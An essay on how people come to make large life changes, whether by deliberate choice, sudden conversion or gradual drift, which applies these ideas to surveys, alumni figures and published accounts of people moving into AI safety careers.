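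Some familiar ways of finding out what one wants are less useful here. In *A Problem in Happiness*, Gretchen Rubin (2009) describes asking an engaged friend how she would feel if something made the wedding impossible. The friend said she would be relieved, but she married anyway and divorced a year later. In a note to *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit quotes a poem by Piet Hein that recommends tossing a coin, because while it is in the air you suddenly know what you are hoping for. Both tests can show someone that she is going along with a step she doesn't want. But the drifting engineer does want the next step, and neither test would tell her whether she would have wanted it a year ago.

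Later satisfaction doesn't settle the question either, because the choice itself may produce that satisfaction, as Deborah's case showed. Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, adds that people seem content after a frontal lobotomy, but that this is no reason to have one. Her example is extreme, because a lobotomy damages judgment, while a fellowship presumably improves it in some ways. But the engineer would still learn more by asking former fellows what they gave up than whether they are happy.

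All these tests assume that she started with a preference that a trial could reveal or alter. But McCoy and Ullman report evidence that people often construct preferences on the spot. In one experiment, researchers first asked some people whether they would pay $10 to hear their professor read poetry, and asked others whether they would attend if they were paid $10. Those who had considered paying found the reading more attractive. If a question can change how people see an event, someone who has never thought about working in AI safety may have no settled view of it. The −3 and −5 in the table may then correspond to nothing in her mind, and drifting can't go against a preference she never had. However, the experiment was about an evening's entertainment, and the engineer surely had firm views about some of what she gave up, such as her salary and her weekends.

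### The rising cost of going back

The drifter's steps may be easy to undo at first and hard to undo a year later. In the trial example, she lost nothing by returning to the old job. Suppose instead that she would lose 2. The trial is then worth (0.4 × 10) − (0.6 × 2) − 1 = 1.8. If she would lose about 3.3, the trial is no better than leaping. If she would lose 5, she might as well stay even when the work doesn't suit her, because returning would be just as bad. The trial is then worth 0, which is less than leaping without it.

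Leaving gets harder for the engineer for several reasons. Her knowledge of payment systems goes out of date, and fewer employers can use what she has learned about testing AI models. She sees less of her old colleagues, and most of her new friends work in AI safety. She earns half her former salary and saves less, so she would have less to live on while looking for another job. Once she has told everyone how urgent the work is, leaving may look like taking it back. Nobody has to intend any of this, and she may not notice it, because she doesn't face these difficulties until she tries to leave.

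Exit costs are different from the time and effort she has already spent. The months she gave to the fellowship are gone whether she stays or leaves, so they are no reason to stay. An outdated skill is a reason, because she would have to work to recover it if she left. It can therefore be rational for her to stay in a life that it wasn't rational to enter. Her friendships are more complicated. Losing these friends wouldn't matter by the preferences she started with, since she hadn't met them, but by her present preferences it may be the highest exit cost of all. It would be odd to tell her to ignore that loss because she made the friends by accident.

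She can reduce exit costs if she thinks of them early. Ullmann-Margalit and Sunstein allow for mixed strategies, and one device they discuss is a presumption, a default that a person follows unless she finds good reason not to. Before the fellowship, the engineer could adopt a presumption that she will go back afterwards unless the work meets the list she wrote at the start. She could also keep her flat and see her old colleagues once a month. Keeping the flat makes the trial more expensive, and she may later ignore the presumption, but these steps help prevent staying from becoming the default.

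### Did the drifter avoid responsibility?

Ullmann-Margalit and Sunstein say that one reason people take small steps is to avoid or put off responsibility for a large change. A critic could say that the drifter avoids it altogether. If an old friend asks why she gave up her career, she can explain the course, the project and the fellowship, but she can't say that she decided to give it up. She never faced the question an opter agonises over, whether to take up a new life, and by the time somebody asks it, she answers it using her new values.

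She can reply that none of her steps was unreasonable. Asking whether every evening course might transform one's life would be absurd, and anyone who tried would belong in the table's last row, as Hamlet does. This seems right about each step, but it doesn't clear her completely, because a smoker can also defend each cigarette. If the drifter is at fault, it must be for failing to ask where the steps were leading once she had evidence that they were leading somewhere.

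She had that evidence by the time she asked for three months' leave, because she had already gone further than she meant to twice. She was also about to make returning harder, so it was a reasonable time to stop and think. If she didn't, she was somewhat careless, though less so than someone who notices the pattern and avoids thinking about it. Paul would separate responsibility for a choice from praise or blame for its outcome, because a person may be unable to foresee who she will become. Paul is discussing people who know they are making a transformative choice, but the distinction fits drifters too. The engineer is responsible for taking the fellowship, but she deserves blame for how it changed her only as far as she could have foreseen it.

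A happy outcome doesn't remove this fault. Rubin says she drifted into law school because she didn't know what else to do and thought it would keep her options open. She is very glad she went, but she doesn't credit her own judgment. She thinks the occasional happy results of drifting are part of its "dangerous appeal", since a great many people who go to law school are not happy they went. Similarly, if Chang is right that people can commit themselves without a conscious effort of will, the engineer may by now have created her own reasons to stay, but those reasons came too late to justify how she got there.

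### Callard's aspiration

The philosopher Agnes Callard uses the term aspiration for a kind of gradual change that a person can take responsibility for from the start. Her example is someone who sets out to appreciate classical music before it means much to her. This person can't fully justify the effort by the music's value, because she doesn't yet grasp it, but she also isn't only after something she already understands, such as a good mark in a music class. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Callard distinguishes aspiration from ambition. Roughly, an ambitious person pursues something whose worth she already sees, while an aspirant is trying to learn to see it.

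Callard thinks that familiar kinds of reason can't explain what the aspirant does, so in *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) she introduces a new kind, the proleptic, or anticipatory, reason. Someone who acts on a proleptic reason knows that her appreciation of a value is defective and feels that she ought to improve it. Part of her reason is what already appeals to her, such as the company of a friend who loves music, and part is the value she hopes to appreciate in the end.

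An engineer could take the reading course as an aspirant. Suppose she accepts that AI systems might harm a great many people, but this doesn't move her and she thinks it should. She takes the course to become more like people she admires who are moved by it. Unlike a drifter, she knows she is trying to change. Someone following the small-step strategy uses each step to find out whether the new life suits their existing values, whereas the aspirant thinks her values need improving. If the fellowship is worth −3 to her by her starting preferences, she may go anyway, much as a music student sits through a concert that bores her.

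Ullmann-Margalit's three modes leave out the person who changes slowly and on purpose, a case that Callard adds. *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book in The Philosophers' Magazine, says that Ullmann-Margalit and Paul still assume that deliberation ends in a simple decision to be changed, after which the change follows its own course. This is fair to Ullmann-Margalit's account of opting, but it overlooks drifting, which involves no such decision. Drifting still doesn't cover Callard's case, because a drifter isn't trying to change.

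Her account also gives the aspirant a way to tell that a step has failed. A drifter's next step only has to look attractive to her, but an aspirant can ask after six months whether she understands the value any better, and if she doesn't, she has a reason to stop. In Aeon's *How the philosophical paradox of aspiration is resolved by a new theory*, a video based on her book, Callard argues that people can be responsible for creating themselves in this way. Someone who began by drifting could take on that responsibility later. If the engineer notices during the weekend project that her priorities are changing, she can ask whether she wants them to keep changing, and either continue as an aspirant or stop.

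Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, agrees that Callard has found a real phenomenon but thinks she explains it badly. He argues that, on her account, aspirants don't actually want to do what they are doing and feel only an intellectual respect for it. The criticism has some force for careers. Many people who grow into a kind of work enjoy part of it from the beginning, and come to care about the rest because of that part. The engineer liked the weekend project before she cared much about the dangers of AI. If liking one part of a pursuit is an ordinary reason to do more of it, she may not need a proleptic reason, and the line between aspiring and drifting is less sharp than Callard's examples suggest. The difference would then be whether she knows that her values are changing and approves.

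Aspiration answers Ullmann-Margalit's argument from discontinuity for some people. An aspirant thinks her present appreciation is defective and wants the later one, so her old rationality base already gives the new one some authority. When she looks back and approves, her earlier self would have agreed that the later judgment was better informed. But the man who feared becoming a boring parent had no such wish, so Callard's account gives him no reason to have the child. The engineer who rated moving 4 now and 9 later is in the same position unless she also thinks her present rating is defective.

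An aspirant can also be mistaken about which of her values are defective. A young communist might have felt ashamed of his squeamishness about executions and worked to overcome it. He would have changed knowingly, taken responsibility for the change and approved of the result, but he would have been better off keeping the squeamishness. Callard's account explains how someone can have a reason to work towards a value she doesn't yet fully grasp, but it doesn't show that the value is worth grasping.

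The aspiring engineer faces this danger too. If she blames every doubt on her own immaturity, boredom, missing her old work and disliking the people will all look like reasons to try harder, and no experience could persuade her to stop. Before she starts, she could decide which reasons for doubt she will always take seriously, such as a colleague's evidence that the tests don't work or her sister's opinion that she has become unkind.

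## How can one tell which way a real career change happened?

Whether a person opted, converted or drifted depends on what she believed while her life was changing. Other people can't observe those beliefs. They usually have only her own account, often from years later, and perhaps some emails, applications and contracts from the time. To interpret this evidence, they need to know what traces opting, converting and drifting each tend to leave.

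### Traces of the three modes

If the engineer opted, she should be able to name the day she decided, and there should be signs that she might have stayed. Perhaps she asked her manager about the promotion the same week she talked to people who had moved. Years later, she should still have something to say about the career she gave up, whether or not she regrets it.

If someone converted, the interval between some trigger and her new view should be short. For example, she might never mention AI in her messages in March, then write in May as though the matter were settled. She could give many reasons for the new work but almost none for the old. A short interval can mislead, though, if the change had been developing unnoticed, as William James thought possible.

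If she drifted, there should be many small commitments and no day on which she decided to change careers. Her reasons for the change as a whole should also appear late. She joined the reading course because a colleague invited her, and she did not write that the dangers of AI were urgent until halfway through the fellowship. If she later says she joined the course because of that urgency, her account conflicts with the dates.

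| | Opted | Converted | Drifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her messages in the months before | The case for staying and the case for going | No interest, then soon a settled view | Plans for the next course or project |
| When her reasons for the whole change appear | Before she commits herself | Soon after the trigger | After most of the steps |
| What she typically says later | "I could have stayed" | "I had no choice" | "One thing led to another" |

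What matters most is whether she still regarded the question as open in the weeks before she signed her contract.

### What surveys find about big decisions

*An investigation of big life decisions* (Camilleri, 2023) describes three exploratory studies. In the first, Camilleri asked 62 people what makes a decision big and drew ten features from their answers, such as being rare, costly and hard to undo. In the second, he asked 120 others how common and how important various big decisions were. In the third, the main study, 658 American adults in their twenties to seventies described the ten biggest decisions they had made. They rated each one on how long they had thought about it, how much they had relied on intuition or analysis, how confident they had been and how good it looked in retrospect, among other things.

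Starting a new job was the decision people listed most often. But on average they ranked career decisions as less important than decisions about relationships and family, so many of the new jobs were probably ordinary job changes. People rated about three quarters of all their decisions as good.

People tended to rate a decision higher if they remembered making it carefully, but the link was weak. A decision's rating had a correlation of 0.17 with how analytic the decision had been and 0.12 with time spent thinking. Squaring these correlations shows that ratings shared about 3% of their variation with analysis and a little over 1% with time. The correlation with confidence was stronger, at 0.37, or about 14% of the variation. The decisions people ranked as more important had taken very slightly longer, but had also been very slightly more intuitive.

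These results can't show how common each mode is, because Camilleri counted only decisions in which a person knowingly chose between options and expected large consequences. Participants had to type in the options. A convert who had seen only one possible life would have had to think of an alternative, and a drifter would have had to describe a series of steps as a single choice. Camilleri's list of decision types even includes beginning an addiction, which few people can have chosen as deliberately as they would a house.

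Shahar Hechtlinger and her colleagues started with books, blog posts and news articles in which people described big decisions, and matched these descriptions to simple strategies. In her interview with the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Hechtlinger describes how Jeff Bezos chose to leave a steady job and start an internet company. As she reconstructs it, he imagined himself as an old man and asked whether he would regret having tried. He thought he wouldn't, but that he would regret not having tried. He didn't need to estimate any probabilities. She warns that her team reconstructed all of these cases, and that the people may have decided slightly differently.

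Her team then surveyed a representative sample of roughly a thousand people in the UK about big decisions they had made in the previous two years. Most had used simple strategies that avoided trade-offs. When the researchers asked how someone else should make the same decision, most recommended a more complex strategy that weighed trade-offs. Users of both kinds of strategy reported little regret.

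In the preprint *How people make the most important decisions in their lives*, Hechtlinger and colleagues report a wider set of five studies in the UK, the US, India, Nigeria and Germany. In all five countries, people relied mainly on simple strategies, and those who did were as satisfied with the results as those who had deliberated in more complex ways. The gap between what people did and what they recommended appeared only in the Western countries. The finding on satisfaction is an association, so it doesn't show that deliberating is useless. People may deliberate more when a decision is harder, and would perhaps have done worse if they hadn't.

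This seems to conflict with Camilleri's finding that people rate analytic decisions higher, but his correlation was small and the two studies measured different things. Camilleri asked people to place each decision on a scale from intuition to analysis, sometimes decades after making it, while the British participants described recent decisions.

### Deliberation, speed and regret as evidence

Most people who knowingly make a big decision apparently don't draw up a balance sheet, so the lack of one is weak evidence that someone didn't opt. *Transformative decisions* (Reuter and Messerli, 2018) also presents data suggesting that what the new life would feel like often plays only a minor part in such decisions. An engineer can therefore have opted without comparing her two futures in any detail. If she does describe a careful comparison, she may be describing how she thinks people ought to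 decide rather than how she decided.

A simple strategy for choosing can also make opting sound like conversion. Hechtlinger describes elimination by aspects, in which a person drops every option that fails her most important requirement, then every option that fails the next, until one remains. An engineer who did this could truthfully say that she had only one option left, although she began with five. Galotti (2007), in *Decision Structuring in Important Real-Life Choices*, compared five studies of real decisions and found that people considered few options at first and fewer over time. An account that starts in the last week before the decision may therefore leave out the alternatives.

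The speed of a decision is also weak evidence of how the change happened, since someone can answer Bezos's two questions in an afternoon. A quick decision is evidence of conversion only if the person's values had changed before she made it.

Regret is a poor sign of opting because people report little of it. Hechtlinger speculates that people who can't reverse a decision find ways to explain to themselves why they are better off. Camilleri asked how good a decision looked rather than whether people regretted it, and he points out that someone may rate a decision badly without wishing to take it back. A better sign of opting is that the engineer can still say what was good about the life she turned down.

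### How hindsight changes the story

Camilleri admits he found it difficult to counter outcome bias, people's tendency to judge a past decision by how it turned out. This bias may affect his strongest result, that people rated decisions higher when they remembered feeling confident. He suggests the best option may have been more obvious in those cases. But people rated the outcome and recalled their confidence in the same sitting, so some may have remembered being sure because things went well.

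In the same way, an opter who is happy in her new job may forget that she ever hesitated. A drifter may make the opposite mistake. Camilleri's participants in every age group recalled more big decisions from their twenties than from any other decade. One explanation is that people search their memories using a standard list of life events, such as finishing a degree or getting married. That list includes new jobs but not reading courses, so the drifter may remember accepting the job as the decision and forget the course.

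Camilleri cites earlier work by Galotti in which people's feelings about a decision didn't seem to affect their recall of it. That is some reason to trust what people say about the options they considered, though perhaps less so what they say about how sure they were.

### How converts rebuild their past

The sociology of religion gives a stronger reason for caution. David Snow spent a year and a half as a participant observer in Nichiren Shoshu of America, a Buddhist movement of Japanese origin that recruited energetically. He noticed that some members talked differently from others. In *The Convert as a Social Type* (1983), Snow and Machalek argue that this way of talking identifies a convert.

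Snow and Machalek list four features of converts. Converts reinterpret their past in the light of the new belief, which they call biographical reconstruction. They explain nearly everything by one kind of cause. They resist comparing their own movement with others. They also act as converts in every part of life. For example, one member of a movement they studied, an ambitious tennis player, said that recent tournaments had felt like playing for world peace.

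Converts usually come to see their old lives as worse than they did before. A sixteen-year-old said that before she joined she had been "really a bum", and a married couple who had thought themselves happy discovered that barriers had existed between them. Snow and Machalek think converts judge the past from their present outlook and may exaggerate or even invent events to make the two fit, but don't consider this lying. They conclude that converts' accounts of their lives and motives before conversion are "immediately suspect", and that researchers who rely only on those accounts can't explain why people convert. They think the same pattern occurs in politics, psychotherapy and occupations.

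Their argument allows an observer to learn someone's present outlook from how that person talks, but not how the person came by it. After five years among people who share the outlook, an engineer who opted, or who drifted in through an evening course, might talk exactly like a convert.

Snow and Machalek support their claims with quotations from one movement and from published accounts, but don't count how many converts talk this way. In *Conversion, Personal Identity, Life History*, Bögre compared Hare Krishna monks with more loosely attached followers and found the features in their full form mainly among the monks. This suggests that an account is less trustworthy the more the teller's life depends on the group.

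Communities also teach people how to tell the story of their change. At Nichiren Shoshu's recruitment meetings, members gave testimonies called "experiences", and newcomers who came regularly would have heard many of these before giving their own. Snow, a sociologist who was there to study the movement, gave one himself when called upon, so the form of the story is weak evidence that the teller went through the change. The folklore article *Toward the Folkloristic Study of Latter-day Saint Conversion Narratives* argues more broadly that personal stories reflect the teller's social and ideological surroundings.

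The pattern can differ between groups. The St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology lists six motifs that the sociologists John Lofland and Norman Skonovd found in converts' stories. In the intellectual motif a person comes to accept certain beliefs, in the affectional one relationships bring her in, and in the experimental one she takes part in the group's activities. The experimental motif sounds much like drifting. One conversion can involve several motifs, so a member has some choice about which to stress. In a group that prizes argument, someone who came because of a friend may learn to begin her story with a book.

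Some made-up numbers illustrate how much this matters. Suppose that, before hearing any evidence, an observer thinks the engineer is equally likely to have opted, converted or drifted. The last column gives the probability of the most likely mode after the observer hears the evidence.

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if she opted | If she converted | If she drifted | Likeliest mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
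| She says "I had no choice", and nobody taught her to | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | Converted, 0.60 |
| She says it in a group where most people do | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Converted, 0.39 |
| She wrote a letter at the time weighing both jobs | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Opted, 0.83 |

In the second case, her statement barely changes the observer's initial one-third probability that she opted. The letter is much stronger evidence because converts and drifters would seldom write one. Not finding a letter is weaker evidence, since under these numbers half of all opters never write one, and the probability falls only to 0.21.

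Warburg notes in *Theorising conversion* that researchers usually collect their data on conversions afterwards, because outsiders rarely record them as they happen. Career changes are easier to trace, since most people who change jobs leave behind applications and messages.

### Questions to put to an account

1. **When did she write it, and for whom?** An email to her sister during the two weeks is better evidence than a profile on her new employer's website five years later.
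2. **What had she already committed herself to when she first considered the change as a whole?** If she had committed herself to nothing, she probably didn't drift. If she had already taken leave and moved house, she probably did, at least up to that point.
3. **Could she have said no, and what would she have done instead?** A named alternative with some merits points to opting. "I would have gone on wasting my time" points to conversion, or to an opter who has since adopted the group's view of her old life.
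4. **How soon after the event she credits did she talk or act differently?** A few weeks suggests conversion. If she had been taking courses for a year before she read the book that she says changed her mind, the book probably didn't start the change.
5. **What does she mean by "I had no choice"?** She may mean that she was convinced, but she may also mean that she had lost her job, felt obliged to someone, or had eliminated the other options one by one.
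6. **Does someone who knew her before tell the same story?** A former colleague who remembers her agonising can correct an account in which everything was obvious.

Some answers leave the mode unclear, however detailed they are. A list of courses, fellowships and jobs fits drifting, the small-step strategy and Callard's aspiration. "I thought about it for a long time" fits an opter, but also a convert whose doubts took years to develop. Satisfaction with the new life fits every mode. The most common short account, in which someone read a book, became convinced and changed jobs, also fits every mode unless a record from the time or a witness shows what they thought of their old job in the month before they left it.

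## How do people enter AI safety work?

The engineer at the payments company was easy to classify as opting, converting or drifting because her story included her thoughts. For real people who have moved into AI safety, the evidence is survey answers, alumni statistics and short accounts of how they got there, none of it collected to find out how the move changed them. This evidence still gives some idea of how long it takes to enter the field, what people credit for their move, and whether they had made up their minds before they started.

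### A small field with a long queue

The number of people working full time on reducing the risks of advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to more than a thousand by 2025, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding* by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on doing good through their careers. A count of staff at organisations known for AI safety work gives similar numbers, equivalent to about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. Of those 1,100, roughly 600 did technical research and the other 500 worked on policy, advocacy and similar things.

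The staff count could be too high or too low. It relies on guesses about how much of a broad institute's work concerns AI safety, and some of those guesses are probably too high. It also misses academics who do relevant research but don't call it AI safety, and some Chinese groups. It counts 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre in Berkeley, but a member of the centre estimates 18.

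BlueDot Impact, which runs short online courses on AI safety, says that "only a few thousand people" are working to make AI go well. 80,000 Hours reports that BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people and that nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety roles. If the field had only the 1,100 people in the staff count, almost all of them would be former BlueDot students, which isn't plausible. So either the field is much larger than that, or BlueDot counts more jobs as AI safety roles than the staff count does.

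The number of people trying to get in is large by comparison. 80,000 Hours reports that Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support newcomers, estimate the field will train about 2,000 research fellows in 2026 but only about 300 fellows for other kinds of work. A fellowship is usually a placement of a few months with a mentor. Permanent jobs are much scarcer, and one organisation received 670 applications for a single post. Many entrants therefore spend months on courses, volunteering or temporary posts before they get a job. Such a person could be drifting, deliberately testing the work, or already converted and waiting for a vacancy.

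### What people credit

In 2023, Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, ran its second survey of what shaped the careers of people in and around the field. Asya Bergal (2026) reports the results in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. The survey asked 329 people to list, without prompting, the four influences that mattered most to their current path. A quarter (82) named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours, and 12% named conferences run by the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how people can do the most good. The writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI since the early 2000s, came next at 11%.

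People mentioned reading nearly as often as gatherings. Yudkowsky and five other authors, including the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, received 101 mentions in total, while university groups and conferences received 120. Each person could list four influences, so many probably listed both kinds. A student may also read the book that convinces her because her group chose it, or look for a group because of a book. The two totals therefore can't be used as counts of converts and drifters.

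Bergal also reports that 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding, and she uses this figure to argue that such programmes change careers. But the funder chose whom to ask, and Eli Rose, who ran the 2020 round, explains that his team focused on people who were likely to have been influenced fairly recently, if at all. Such a sample can help show which programmes reach people, but it is a poor guide to how many people enter the field without one. The respondents also included people who worked on other global catastrophes, or who only seemed likely to take up such work.

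Members of the effective altruism movement answer similar questions every couple of years, though many of them work on other causes. About 2,000 took part in 2024. The most common ways they had first heard of the movement were through a personal contact (18%) and through 80,000 Hours (16%). The median respondent ticked three things as important for getting involved. Among highly engaged members, 61% ticked personal contact with others in the movement, compared with 27% of the less engaged. Perhaps the highly engaged were drawn in by friends, or perhaps they made more friends as they became more involved.

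People seldom seem to give one book or one person all the credit. This is weak evidence for gradual change, because someone can convert in an afternoon and still credit the friend who lent her the book. None of these questions covers whether people still saw their old life as possible, which matters most for telling the modes apart.

### Alumni figures

MATS, one of the best-known research fellowships, places about 120 people a round with mentors. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024), which covers its first four rounds, found that 78% of the 72 alumni who answered a survey were working on alignment or control, meaning roughly how to make AI systems do what people intend and how to limit the damage if they don't. Only 46% of all alumni replied, so the true share could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the others were doing such work, to about 90%, if all of them were.

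Some alumni changed their lives much less than others. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* quotes one who had a university post on unrelated topics and thought about alignment in their spare time. Three others said they were working on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful.

MATS (2026) reported a later survey, from 2025, of 123 alumni and warned that keen and successful alumni were more likely to reply. Its figures for each round show 83% to 100% of respondents at AI safety organisations, but the written summary beneath them gives 50–80% or more, so even this optimistic estimate is uncertain. Thirty-two alumni credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. All of these would help someone who already knew what she wanted to do. None is a change in what the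 person cared about, though the survey may not have offered that answer.

BlueDot's records suggest more directly that many students have largely decided to work on AI safety before they take a course. Of the people who took its 2022 alignment course, 18 were working roughly full time on AI safety when it began and 123 were two years later. BlueDot estimated that 20 of the 105 newcomers, about a fifth, would not have been in the field without the course, and that it had sped up the other 85. BlueDot now advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months.

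Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, criticises that figure in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) because BlueDot doesn't define an impactful role or say how many graduates it counted. She audited 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison with people it turned away, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. She also cites MATS's finding that 30% of its alumni would have come without a stipend, and suggests that such people would probably have entered the field anyway. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, replied that its main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, not to be the only reason they get there.

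If she is right, this also matters for classifying entrants. A CV that lists a course, a fellowship and then a job looks like the record of a drift, but a convert has to enter the field by the same routes. Long chains of fellowships are also less common than one might expect. Among 647 people who had held one of nine leading fellowships, 139 (about a fifth) had held another, although this count excludes reading groups and short courses, where drifting is most likely to start.

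Thomas-Walters proposes that programmes wait eighteen months, then compare applicants who just got a place with those who just missed one, to see whether the programme moves people into jobs. To find out how people change, a researcher could use the application forms, with the applicants' consent. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and the first stage asked about their motivation. Their answers are dated statements from before the fellowship, which is a better record than most converts leave. But applicants want a place, so they will tend to overstate how convinced they already were, and some drifters would look like converts.

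### Twelve accounts

Twelve published accounts give enough detail to try out the questions about timing, alternatives and audience. Four people wrote their own accounts. The other eight told Bergal how they came to do their work, and she published summaries written by the AI model Claude and lightly edited by her or by them. She had asked people whose work she thinks highly of, so the eight include no failures.

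*Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) is the most useful account because Marais wrote it only about half a year after the events. She was a freelance web designer, worried about what AI was doing to her trade, when a website recommended a video about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. The risks in it "immediately gripped" her. She read more and took an introductory course on effective altruism. By the end of the course, she was sure she wanted to focus on AI safety. Only then did she volunteer to redesign web pages for two organisations, book careers advice and start treating her paid work "like a side project". By June 2026 she had some promising leads but no paid work in the field.

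Her conviction came before nearly all of her steps, and she mentions nothing good about staying in web design, so she is closer to converting than to drifting. She took the small steps that followed to act on that conviction. But if AI was making her trade less secure, her old life may have stopped looking like a real alternative partly for economic reasons, which counts against this reading.

Marius Hobbhahn's story, as Bergal presents it, is the clearest case of a book leading someone into AI safety work. In his first week at university in 2015, someone handed him Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He studied cognitive science and computer science, then took a master's degree and began a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for AI safety work. In 2023 he paused the doctorate for MATS and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. If the summary is accurate, a single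 conviction guided about seven years of study. But a student in his first week has little settled life to convert from, and Bergal doesn't say what he would otherwise have done.

Adam is the clearest drifter. At Harvard he joined an AI safety reading group, liked its members very much and made most of his close friends there. The problem seemed increasingly urgent to him as language models improved. He met the researcher Buck Shlegeris at a retreat and applied to MATS. He enjoyed the fellowship so much that he took time off from his studies, and he has worked in the same place ever since. Each step led to the next, and the summary doesn't mention a point where he decided to give anything up.

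Gabe's path is similar. Someone gave him *The Precipice*, Ord's book on existential risk, when he arrived at university. He then had weekly dinners with other students, attended a workshop and a bootcamp, did an internship, and ran the student group. Several people "eventually convinced" him to join OpenAI. It sounds as if he hesitated before joining, so he may have drifted into the field and then opted within it. Rachel started an effective altruism group, helped to run retreats, tried AI safety research, decided against it and built websites for a while before founding a conference. Catherine argued about AI with friends, and later took a fellowship because someone in her university group told her to. She and Rachel both seem to have drifted, although the arguments with friends mean that reasons played a larger part for Catherine.

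Four people seem to have kept the same broad aim but changed their minds about how to serve it. Ryan Kidd moved from climate activism to modelling nuclear winter and then, after reading *The Precipice*, to AI. Aric had looked for the most effective charities as a teenager, and came out of a 2022 workshop persuaded that AI safety was a big deal. Max believed at school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and that it was important for it to go well, but he didn't know that anyone worked on the problem. He later went to California for a planned three days, stayed six weeks, and drifted into a job that served a concern he already had.

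Paul Davidson, a former technology manager at Expedia, belongs with them. After 18 years in the industry, he went looking for more meaningful work and first focused seriously on climate and clean energy. A careers bootcamp and BlueDot's courses left him "increasingly convinced" that AI safety needed him more. He still lists a software product role as his second choice. Any deep change in his values probably came before he chose between causes, when he decided that his old kind of work wasn't meaningful enough, and his profile doesn't describe that change.

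The other two are harder to place. *15 Unconventional Ways I Used My Generalist Background* is by someone who ran a school in Abu Dhabi for ten years and later became an adviser in AI safety. In November 2024, the writer began coaching the director of an AI safety organisation weekly and found they "genuinely loved doing" it. The writer presents this and the other steps as a deliberate move into high-impact work, which fits the small-step strategy, but a drifter could also describe their steps as a list of methods afterwards. In *My First AI Safety Workshop*, kyungeunlim (2026) says only that a fellowship in Cambridge led to joining the field, which fits every mode.

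| Person | Position at the start | Which came first? | Other path mentioned | Closest description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marais | Freelance web designer | Conviction | None | Converting, then small steps |
| Hobbhahn | New student | Conviction | None | Converting |
| Adam | Student | Both together | None | Drifting |
| Gabe | New student | Steps | None | Drifting, perhaps opting at the end |
| Rachel | School pupil | Steps | Web development | Drifting |
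| Catherine | School pupil | Steps, then arguments | None | Drifting |
| Ryan Kidd | Physics doctorate | A broad aim | Climate, nuclear winter | Same aim, new belief |
| Aric | Teenager | A broad aim | None | Same aim, new belief |
| Max | School pupil | Conviction | None | Same aim, found a job that served it |
| Davidson | 18 years in technology | A broad aim | Climate, software | Same aim, new belief |
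| School principal | Ten years running a school | A broad aim | None | Small-step strategy |
| kyungeunlim | Not given | Not given | None | Unclear |

This illustrates how to apply the questions, and the totals don't measure how common each mode is. Even so, all four likely drifters were among the eight people Bergal asked, and none of the four who chose to write about themselves clearly drifted. People who drift have less of a story to tell and less reason to publish it, so a search for first-person accounts will usually miss them.

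Nobody in the table is a clear case of opting, either. Most of the twelve were too young to have an established career to give up, and a short summary would probably leave out two weeks of doubt. The table also doesn't include people who faced the decision and declined.

### Changed beliefs or changed values?

In Ullmann-Margalit's account, learning a new fact doesn't transform anybody, which makes Adam harder to classify. He thought from an early age that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would be frightening, but assumed nobody would build it in his lifetime. If the progress of language models changed only that assumption, he acted on values he had always had, and his case looks like Ryan Kidd's.

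One way to tell the two apart is to imagine that Adam learned tomorrow that dangerous AI was a century away. If he would happily go back to what he was studying before, the work changed his plans without changing him much. If he would find his old subject dull, or look for some other way to stay among the same people, his values have changed too. Having met most of his close friends through the reading group makes the second more likely. Similarly, if the argument about AI turned out to be wrong, the engineer who resigned after the meeting about the checkout button might return to payment systems, or she might find that she never could.

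Some researchers from the years before most of the programmes existed also seem to have changed their minds because of arguments. Alex Turner was doing a doctorate in artificial intelligence in 2017 when he read *Superintelligence*, which convinced him that AI safety was a serious problem. He then looked into whether the work would suit him, studied a lot of mathematics, won an internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and changed both his research topic and his supervisor. The reversal was large and fairly sudden, but he already knew the field and tested his fitness for the new work before committing. He is one of eleven safety researchers who described their careers in interviews in the early 2020s, three of whom named *Superintelligence* as particularly important to their decision. All eleven knew the effective altruism movement or the related rationalist community, which tries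 to improve how people reason, so none came to the argument entirely from outside.

Such histories are difficult to check from what people say later, and hiring in AI safety makes this harder. At a conference in London, Marais heard that she should next become more visible and signal her alignment, meaning her agreement with the field's aims. Five people involved in hiring, interviewed in 2026, described questions used to judge a candidate's values by whether she has attended the right events and knows the right vocabulary. At least one applicant tried describing the same experience differently depending on whether an organisation seemed to want commitment or competence. So a person who took an ordinary job, or who drifted in, has good reasons to learn early on to talk like a convert. Snow and Machalek found that converts talk in a recognisable way, but in AI safety some of that talk also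 helps people get hired.

### Leaving a senior career

Opting should be easiest to find among people with a lot to give up. In 2026, interviewers spoke to 18 professionals who were trying to get into AI safety or had recently succeeded. They and the project's other experienced participants had worked for an average of 15 years, in fields including law, government, healthcare and technology. At least three of the 18 had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. Others kept their jobs and spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses and unpaid projects. Most interviewees came forward after reading an earlier article about problems with hiring in the field, so the group probably contains more frustrated applicants than usual.

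These people almost certainly knew they were making a big change. One went through eight stages of tests and interviews over eight months for a post managing a small team. At every stage of such a process, a candidate has to decide whether to continue, so she is much less likely to drift through it than through a reading group, which is open to anyone and takes little effort. Thirteen of the professionals said this was the most complicated career move they had made.

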